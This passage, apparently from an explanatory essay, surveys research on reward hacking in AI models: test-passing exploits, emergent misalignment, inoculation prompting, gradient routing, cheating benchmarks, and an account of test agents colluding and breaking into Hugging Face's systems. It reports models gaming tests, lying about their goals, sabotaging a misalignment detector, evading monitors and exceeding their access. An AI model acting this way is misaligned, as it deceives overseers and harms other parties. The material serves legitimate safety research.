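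This is close to testing whether the CoastRunners boat would keep circling after the targets were gone, a test that OpenAI did not report. Gui concludes that the models learned a shortcut in leaky training environments. But Gui did not observe their training, and they could have picked up the same habits from text about Git or from a general tendency to keep trying. Some of the behaviour Gui counts, such as listing the software libraries on the machine, is also normal engineering, and Gui mentions no instruction against looking up the fix. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such searches in the same sandbox, apart from some package queries that Gui considers ordinary work, so the sandbox alone doesn't explain the searches.

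MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the nine models, had been trained by Xiaomi with the precautions described above. It searched for the fix on four of the ten tasks from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. This is consistent with the figure of 2 percent, because Xiaomi counted attempts that relied on a leaked answer, while Gui counted searches that could not succeed. Xiaomi's training could have reinforced such searches. A model that looks for a leaked fix, finds nothing and then repairs the bug itself can still earn the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that the training procedure spreads the credit over everything the model wrote during the attempt, including its search commands.

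## Anthropic's coding experiment: telling a model that exploits are allowed

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a model rewarded during training for cheating on programming tests also began to lie and sabotage work on unrelated tasks. They prevented most of this by adding a few sentences to the training prompt saying that exploits were acceptable, without fixing the flaws or changing the reward.

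### Three exploits and their side effects

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it about three ways to cheat, in some runs by describing them in the prompt and in others by first training it on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that discussed them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these exploits.

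Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, reused the three exploits and explain how they work:

- The submitted program stops the test run and reports success before any failed test can register.
- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- The submission includes a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

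The memorising program in the sorting example at least gave correct output on three lists. These exploits work without a single correct answer.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned with its developers' aims. In one case, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, that admitting this would get it shut down, and that it should tell a plausible lie about wanting to help people. MacDiarmid and colleagues found such deceptive reasoning in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals.

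The researchers also gave the model some of the study's own programming work, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. It attempted such sabotage in 12 percent of trials, though nobody had trained or told it to deceive anyone. After further training on human ratings of its answers, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on something narrow produces bad behaviour across many unrelated tasks.

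Jose and Stastny (2026) point out in *Shallow Beliefs* that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several mixtures of synthetic and ordinary documents and chose one with 1 percent synthetic text, because it caused little misalignment before reinforcement learning and a lot afterwards. This choice made the effect easier to see, so the result is good evidence that exploits can have such side effects, but weaker evidence of how large they usually are.

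### Changing the prompt but not the flaws

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with prompts that contained different statements about the exploits. Jose and Stastny reproduce two of these statements. One requests exploits ("Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity") and says that this will help the developers understand their environments and counts as helpful, aligned behaviour. The other only allows them, by telling the model that its sole goal is to pass the grading script and that the task description is merely a guide. Other versions forbade exploits or called them a sign of misalignment.

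When the prompt requested or allowed exploits, the model still used them more than 99 percent of the time, but its final misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a 2026 post by Arun Jose, summarises Anthropic's finding that when the prompt forbade exploits, the model took longer to learn them but ended up more misaligned. The harshest wording may be an exception, since Jose reads Anthropic's results as showing that it lowered misalignment.

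According to Anthropic, a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. If it is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, it becomes more like a character who cheats, and such characters also lie and sabotage. If the prompt asked for cheating, the same code doesn't imply bad character. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses permissive prompts when it trains Claude, in case some exploits go undetected.

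### Inoculation prompting

Daniel Tan and colleagues proposed the method's name, *inoculation prompting*, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one small experiment, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the line made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

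*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation, that training doesn't need to teach a model to cheat if the prompt already makes it cheat. The paper also reports that the prompts that made the model misbehave most before training tended to protect best against it learning to misbehave.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the chance that a model exploits a flaw is

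p = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + c))

where d is its general disposition to exploit flaws and c is the effect of what the prompt says about them. The disposition starts at −4, and training raises it until d + c reaches 4, which corresponds to exploiting in 98 percent of attempts. After training, the researchers remove the statement, so c returns to 0.

| Statement in the training prompt | c | Exploiting at the start | Rise in d during training | Exploiting afterwards, without the statement |
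|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits requested | 7 | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| No statement | 0 | 2% | 8 | 98% |
| Exploits forbidden | −2 | 0.2% | 10 | 99.8% |

All three models behave the same way by the end of training, but their dispositions differ greatly. A model forbidden to use exploits rarely tries one at first, so it takes longer to learn them, and it has to change more to overcome the prohibition. If a general willingness to cheat is linked to a willingness to deceive, this larger change should also make the model more deceptive, which fits Anthropic's main results.

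The calculation predicts that the harshest wording would do the most damage, but Jose reports the reverse and suggests that models may not take such an implausible warning seriously. Wichers and colleagues also found that some prompts protected a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, even though those prompts had failed to make it cheat. So the amount of pressure to change can't be the whole explanation, and how the model interprets the statement seems to matter too.

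### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's model and environments are private, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did so at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned the exploits in most set-ups, but misalignment was inconsistent. Even the most misaligned models in the main experiments had average rates of misaligned behaviour of only 4 to 13 percent across the tests. Much of that came from one scenario, in which a trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a human colleague, which one model did 65 percent of the time.

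Golechha and colleagues also compared six prompt wordings, with one training run each. The model learned the exploits under all six, soonest when the prompt asked for them and latest when it forbade them. Permitting the exploits had no clear benefit, and on two tests the inoculated models were the most misaligned. In reply to a reader's comment, the team agreed that low rates and wide error bars made this comparison hard to interpret. One run per wording is also too few to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

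Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and changed the expected answers in the tests to wrong ones, so no honest solution could pass. They ran each version of the prompt five times. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and by the end they cheated nearly 100 percent of the time. Models trained with permission cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

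The kind of misbehaviour also varies between experiments. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), describes an Anthropic model trained on 80 production environments that the researchers knew to be exploitable. In simulations, it stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. The version it started from did none of these things. But the trained model appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research, whereas the 2025 model had sabotaged research. Exploiting flaws can therefore lead to quite different dispositions, and neither the reward nor the list of flaws is enough to predict which one will result.

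### A label in the prompt and a label applied afterwards

In Markov decision process notation, the prompt is part of the starting state s₀. Changing one sentence of the prompt does not change the scoring rule R, so an exploit earns the same reward. Based on the implemented design, we would therefore expect the model to learn to exploit the flaws under every wording, and it mostly does. The selected function is also the same each time, because training keeps whatever passes the tests.

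Neither account predicts the difference in lying and sabotage. The model received no reward in the unrelated tests, so knowing what earned reward in training isn't enough to predict how it will behave in them. A better prediction also requires knowing what the model was told about the exploits in its prompt and what it had already learned to associate with cheating.

The intended design, by contrast, changes with the prompt's wording. The same program counts as specification gaming when the prompt forbids exploits but not when it requests them, because using an exploit then achieves the outcome that the instructions describe. This difference had a measurable effect because the statement was in the model's prompt while training was rewarding the exploit.

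An observer's label can affect a system only by entering its input or training data. If OpenAI announced today that circling the lagoon had always been the aim of CoastRunners, the trained boat would steer exactly as before.

Jose and Stastny tested something similar. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present exploits as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. One document retells the CoastRunners boat story as the start of a successful approach to trustworthy AI. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and approve of its own exploits, and it often kept this view through four turns of counterargument from another model.

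The documents didn't prevent misalignment. After learning to cheat, models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, where higher is worse, while models with neither the documents nor a permissive prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, mostly because of one scenario about disabling a monitoring system, but a significant difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. A permissive prompt still reduced misalignment in models that had read the documents, though one of the two wordings worked unreliably.

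Jose and Stastny also wrote a set of documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't have. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents judged actions this way far more often. They conclude that training on documents can create a new association more easily than it can override the existing one between cheating and misalignment. They tested one model with about 200 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text, and a larger or better-designed collection might override that association. In their experiment, though, a general belief that exploits are acceptable did not have the same effect as permission in the prompt.

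### Flaws that researchers keep on purpose

Most of the flaws in earlier cases were accidents, but MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments because they were exploitable, told the model how to exploit them and left the flaws in place. The researchers wanted the model to cheat so that they could study what happened next. The exploit was therefore a designed part of the experiment, and Dennett's exception for light bulbs built to burn out seems to apply.

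The purpose of an experiment can be the opposite of the purpose stated in its prompt. In the runs that forbade exploits, the researchers told the model not to cheat, but their comparison only worked if it did. Someone who derives a system's function from its designers' goals would have to choose between the purpose of the study and the purpose stated in the task. The stated purpose was more useful for predicting what the model learned, because the model had no access to the purpose of the study.

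The sabotage is harder to call designed under any account. The researchers were looking for misaligned behaviour, but they neither rewarded it nor asked for it. In Sober's terms, training involved selection of a model that sabotages without selection for sabotage, much as CoastRunners training presumably selected boats that caught fire without selecting for the fires. The sabotage also fails Millikan's test of whether a behaviour follows from the design, since nothing in the rules of a coding task entails lying about one's goals.

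A training prompt that permits exploits is also poor evidence that developers want them. Anthropic uses such prompts in ordinary training as a safeguard, but after a series of cybersecurity incidents it wrote that it had renewed its efforts to "fix and remove environments that incentivize misaligned behaviors". The company evidently tells models that exploits are acceptable while trying to remove the flaws that allow them.

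### Does permission merely change the task?

The result is largely unsurprising, because a model told to cheat has been given a different task, and following instructions doesn't make it dishonest. Anthropic explains the effect the same way. But if instructions can change the task, then the environment's rules and reward don't determine it on their own. A model can get the same score for the same code and learn something different, depending on what it was told the task was.

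A more damaging version of the objection is that the model may only have learned to behave differently under different prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues trained two models on an arithmetic game in which the model can rewrite the test that checks its answer. With an extra line in the training prompt, the models exploited this flaw nearly 100 percent of the time. Without the line, they almost stopped exploiting it. The line only told the model that the test would pass perfectly if it did everything without errors, which hardly amounts to permission to rewrite the test.

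Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke examined seven inoculation set-ups in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) and found that any difference between training and test prompts can weaken what a model carries over from training, including skills its makers want. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt, more of both the desired and undesired traits carried over. The benefit of permission may therefore be smaller than some published results indicate. But the difference in prompts can't explain everything. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect, and in Anthropic's experiment, forbidding exploits also changed the prompt but made the model worse.

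If a model's good behaviour depends on the prompt, its bad behaviour may return with the right cue. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment that seemed to be gone still appeared in particular contexts. Testing a model only on ordinary prompts would miss such misalignment.

The effect also depends on what the model already knows about cheating. In Jose's experiments, a simple request to "reward hack" didn't prevent misalignment when the training examples contained subtle, realistic exploits. The prompt that worked included a long sample exploit and most of the instructions Jose used to generate the examples. Jose's best guess is that the model couldn't tell which behaviour the short request covered. These models learned by imitating examples, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But it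 suggests that a developer can't declare a flaw acceptable without describing it fairly well, which isn't possible for flaws that nobody has noticed.

Permission may also encourage exploits. It sped them up in the UK experiment, and Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so developers might prefer to forbid exploits. Hu and colleagues tried five wordings on four models and found that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits but didn't prevent them, and that the models often hid or disguised the exploits in their written reasoning. One model could still identify the three tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

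### Removing the exploit and keeping the skill

In October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues proposed GRAFT, a way to use labels during training without putting them in the prompt. They introduced it on Anthropic's research blog in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. GRAFT is meant for developers who have a monitor, a program that detects some exploits but misses others.

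The obvious way to use such a monitor is to deduct points whenever it detects an exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy task to show the problem with this. A model answers questions about colours and gets 1 point for a correct answer, plus an accidental bonus of 0.1 for certain words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". Without a penalty, the model learns to use both words, but with one, it learns to drop "actually" and keep using "indeed".

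GRAFT leaves the reward alone and changes which parts of the network learn from it:

1. The researchers add two small sets of artificial neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. When the monitor finds no exploit in an attempt, both sets learn from the reward.
3. When it finds one, only the discard set learns, at double strength.
4. In a separate environment without exploits, the model practises with only the keep set switched on.
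5. After training, the researchers delete the discard set.

Updating part of a network in this way is called *gradient routing*. The researchers tested it on the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a monitor that could recognise only one of three kinds of exploit. Under a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable exploit but used another in about 26 percent of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. Deleting the discard set then cut exploits of every kind to almost nothing. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

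In the same test, inoculation prompting reduced exploits without eliminating them, and the model learned less arithmetic. The two methods performed equally well when only half of the prompts allowed cheating. The reinforcement learning experiments used small models and simple monitors, so they don't establish that GRAFT would work on the largest systems.

GRAFT complicates the idea of an implemented design. Two models can train in the same environment with the same reward, yet one cheats and the other doesn't, because their makers used the monitor's labels differently. M alone isn't enough to predict this difference. Forecasting a finished model's behaviour also requires knowing how training turned reward into changes in the network, and what its makers removed afterwards. A monitor's label, like a statement in the prompt, affects the finished model when it is an input to training.

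*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores another use of labels, which is to mark how a model is being evaluated so that it might learn how its behaviour should change under stronger oversight. Unlike inoculation prompting, which tries to cut the connection between flawed feedback and later behaviour, this method keeps the connection. Its developers have run only two small experiments so far.

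### Exploits that pass from one agent to another

Hu and colleagues studied how exploits spread between coding agents that share their work. They trained two models to cheat and gave fresh agents examples of those models' passing programs from other tasks. With ten examples from a model that tampered with the testing software's configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 19 percent when the examples came from a model that stopped the test run early. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like a reusable part of an ordinary test setup, while a bare command to stop looks unrelated to the task.

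On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued along a chain of agents after the agent that started it had left. In one set of chains, agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro added increasingly persuasive justifications for the exploit to the code, so later agents received both the exploit and an argument that it was legitimate.

Training had rewarded the first agents for these exploits, but the experiment did not train the later agents. Their behaviour came from the examples they saw and whatever they had learned before. The selected function of the first agent's exploit explains why there was an exploit to copy, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 copied it so often and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

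## Cheating learned from correct rewards

Claude Opus 4.7 copied other agents' exploits although the experiment never rewarded it for doing so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found the same on a larger scale, with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94 percent copied it, and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Flawed rewards in the models' earlier training could still be the underlying cause, so experiments in which researchers controlled the training provide better evidence.

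### Two meanings of reward hacking

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two phenomena. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the reward function scores higher than the developers wanted. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task in its prompt, regardless of what in its training caused the cheating.

Exploiting a reward and cheating on a task often occur together, as in Anthropic's coding experiment, but either can occur alone. Suppose developers train a chatbot on scores from a second model that rates flattery slightly higher than they intended. The chatbot learns to flatter, which exploits the reward, but it doesn't cheat on anything its users asked for. A model can also cheat without exploiting a reward, as when it writes special code to pass a faulty test even though its training never rewarded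 such code.

We can identify task gaming from a single conversation if we know what the user wanted, but to identify misspecified-reward exploitation we need to know the reward that the model trained on. Two chatbots could flatter users in the same words, one because its reward function favoured flattery and the other because it imitated flattering text, and only their training histories would distinguish them. The essay warns that readers can easily take a demonstration of cheating in a finished model as evidence about its training reward, even when nobody examined the training.

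To tell which rewarded responses were correct, someone with a complete training record still needs some knowledge of what the developers wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, when a program checks the answers, the prompts, responses and checker's verdicts aren't enough to identify the correct responses, even if the record also includes every change to the network. In the sorting example, the record shows a reward of 1 for both the genuine routine and the memorising program. Someone reading the two programs can tell which is the fake only because she already knows what sorting is.

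### Honest answers that taught cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an attempt to produce a cheating model by training it only on honest answers. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems:

1. Each problem came with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. A program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case.
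2. An extra instruction told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, or it would not get a reward. The model cheated in 28 percent of its answers.
3. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem and kept one that another model judged honest, if there was one.
4. They checked the selected answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 answers.
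5. They deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce the 146 answers.

"Perfect labels" means the researchers correctly sorted the final programs into honest and cheating ones and trained the model only on the honest ones. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the selection worked like a reward of 1 for honest programs and 0 for cheating ones.

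On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model cheated significantly more often than the original, and nearly as often as a model trained only on cheats. A reader of the post objected that the comparison with the cheat-trained model is misleading, because that model trained with the instruction to cheat still in its prompts and so may have learned to cheat only when told to. A model trained on honest answers with the instruction kept is a more informative comparison. Its cheating fell, so removing the instruction caused the retrained model's increase.

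The researchers attribute this to the answers containing the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one passage, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case for such tests, then wrote the correct function. The instruction had prompted this kind of reasoning, and training on the answers without the instruction taught the model to produce it unprompted.

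Readers suggested that training makes the model consider cheating more often but also teaches it to decide against cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats in half of the cases where it considers cheating, and that training on honest answers lowers this to a fifth. Suppose also that training without the instruction makes the model consider cheating in 50 percent of its answers, while training with the instruction leaves that rate unchanged.

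| How often the model first considers cheating | Cheating before training | After training with the instruction | After training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% of answers | 20% | 8% | 10% |

This pattern appeared when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the instruction. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. Every model still cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction.

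In Sober's terms, the filter selected for honest programs, and there was selection of reasoning about cheating as a by-product, like the thump of the heart. But this by-product later caused the behaviour the filter was meant to exclude.

The experiment shows only that cheating can increase even when no cheating is rewarded. The researchers tested one kind of task, and they didn't try training on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

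### Documents about cheating

Training a model on documents about cheating can also make it more likely to cheat. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments at Anthropic with two sets of synthetic documents. One set described a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward and often cheats, and the other described a Claude that never cheats. The documents discussed cheating without giving examples of it.

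The researchers trained several models to predict the text of one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited shortcuts, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. In a Claude Haiku model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent with the first set and fell to 2.9 percent with the second. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

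Some of the criteria were vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language, so these percentages partly reflect taste. Overwriting the function that tests a program is a clearer case of cheating, but it was very rare. The Haiku model attempted it in 0.09 percent of cases after training on text about a cheating Claude, compared with 0.02 percent for a model trained on neither set. Further training of the kind developers normally use brought test overwriting back to about zero, though some smaller effects on other tasks remained. The experiment also used around 100 million tokens per set, a much higher concentration of text on one subject than models are normally trained on.

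### Persistence and impossible tests

Sound tasks might also encourage cheating by teaching a model not to give up. On a hard but fair problem, the attempts that earn reward are often those in which the model tried another approach after the first few failed. A model that has learned to do this may try a dishonest approach when no honest one is left. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions this idea as speculation about leading models, and nobody has traced a model's cheating to persistence learned on sound tasks.

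In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested how models behave when they cannot pass a task's tests honestly. They took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, for example 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests also contradict each other. The models could see and edit the tests, but the prompt told them to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passes must therefore have violated the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheated.

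GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are smaller, single-file problems. Some models edited the tests. Others recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or counted how often the test had called a function so that the function could return two different answers for the same input.

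On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. But the loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, and no program could do both. The 92 percent figure therefore partly measures how GPT-5 resolved contradictory instructions.

Two further results fit the persistence hypothesis. Allowing repeated submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised average cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. Letting models end the task and ask for human help cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for its o3, though it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. But a model that had learned to cheat from leaky training tasks might respond in the same way. ImpossibleBench measures task gaming in finished models,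 so its results can't establish which explanation is right.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security start-up Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

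The table's rates come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
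| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve fooling a grader. Faisal describes, for example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was still using. The agent crossed a boundary but didn't exploit a faulty score, so Gray Swan's rates aren't directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's.

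Other tests give very different figures. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted cybersecurity tasks, and 37.1 percent of the passes under ordinary prompts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cheating rates for 13 models ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time in one environment, but only 7 percent after the researcher added a line to the prompt describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher calls these results very tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that Gray Swan's rates hold in ordinary use.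 It is also unclear from the rates why the newest models cheat less, since repaired environments, different training data and better recognition of tests could all lower them.

### Flaws as predictors of exploits

In the perfect-labels experiment, the selection rule rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted it to reward, so the same programs counted as successes under the intended and implemented designs. Reasoning from either design, one would have expected training to make GPT-4o-mini more honest, but it did not. Deciding whether flaws belong to the designed objective wouldn't have helped predict this result, because the reward had no flaw to classify.

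In many cases, a list of an environment's flaws still helps predict what a model will learn. *Steering RL Training* compares models trained with and without a loophole that let them overwrite the function that evaluates their code. Models trained with the loophole exploited it in about 79 percent of their answers on the evaluation problems, compared with about 0 percent for models trained without it. Someone who knew about the loophole would have had good reason to expect this difference.

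But a flaw affects training only if the learner finds it. The doubling rule in the sorting example can't increase the share of memorising programs if the model never writes one, since twice zero is zero. If a model would try an exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit has about a 1 percent chance of coming up in a training run of 10,000 attempts. If it doesn't come up, the reward for it plays no part in training, and the model turns out the same as if the makers had repaired the flaw. If OpenAI had ended its hide-and-seek run before the seekers discovered box surfing, the same rules would have produced agents that didn't surf.

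Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to produce cheating on purpose. Their paper, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports that models from the Qwen family learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Counting the flaws in an environment can therefore overstate how much cheating a model will learn from it.

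### Training data as part of the design

One could argue that the training data is also part of the design, since developers choose it as well as the reward. GPT-4o-mini cheated because of how the researchers built its training set, and the Haiku model cheated because of the documents it read. A description of the design should therefore include the data if it is used to predict a model's behaviour.

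The reply is strongest when the data contains actual cheating. *Countdown-Code* reports that models can learn to cheat from example solutions even when only 1 percent of them contain cheating. Developers would presumably delete those examples if they found them, just as they would fix a bug in a simulator.

It is hard to say which of the documents about Claude are flawed. The set about a Claude that never cheats lowered cheating in the largest model, but it also raised, from 0.5 to 2.2 percent, the share of answers in which the model reasoned about its reward. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents presented honest work as the best way to maximise reward. Checking whether those documents approved of cheating would not have shown whether they were helpful or harmful.

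As with the Sussex laboratory, this reasoning also risks stretching "design" to cover everything that influenced the model. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* discusses a similar argument, that any kind of training has an implicit reward and all bad behaviour comes from flaws in it, and rejects it as unnatural and unhelpfully broad. A narrower rule would count only data that changes the model's behaviour in a controlled comparison. The two sets of documents about Claude meet that standard because they used words related to reward hacking about equally often but moved the rate of cheating in opposite directions.

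## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: flaws in a test rather than in training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test had flaws, but it was an evaluation, so its scores were not used to train the agents. Predicting what the agents would do required knowing what earlier training had taught them, and people disagree about whether such training makes a system try to get high scores.

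### What the test asked and what the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agent is told in its instructions that any other approach will fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

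OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, without access to the internet. Many of them had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against hacking.

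Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

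Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the AI agents that assigned them were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

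OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a main cause of the incident. But it says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

### The test as the agents imagined it

OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could carry out the specified attack, so under the intended design, an agent given an impossible task should have stopped or reported the problem. Under the implemented design, the easiest way to pass was to submit the calculated flag. Neither design explains a break-in at another company. The agents' behaviour makes more sense given the test they believed they were taking, in which passing required both the flag and a convincing record of a legitimate attack.

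The CoastRunners boat could not go wrong in this way for long, because training kept adjusting it to the points the game actually awarded. The ExploitGym agents got no such correction. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't submit the calculated flag, see that it passed, and tell the others.

The intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from goals and information, handles this case better than either version of the design. An agent that wants to pass but has false information about the grader will try to satisfy the grader it imagines. But as with the sorting model, the prediction depends on which goal we ascribe to the agent.

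### What earlier training had rewarded

Unlike ExploitGym's flaws, similar flaws in training had shaped the agents. On May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the shared software service, but it left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it.

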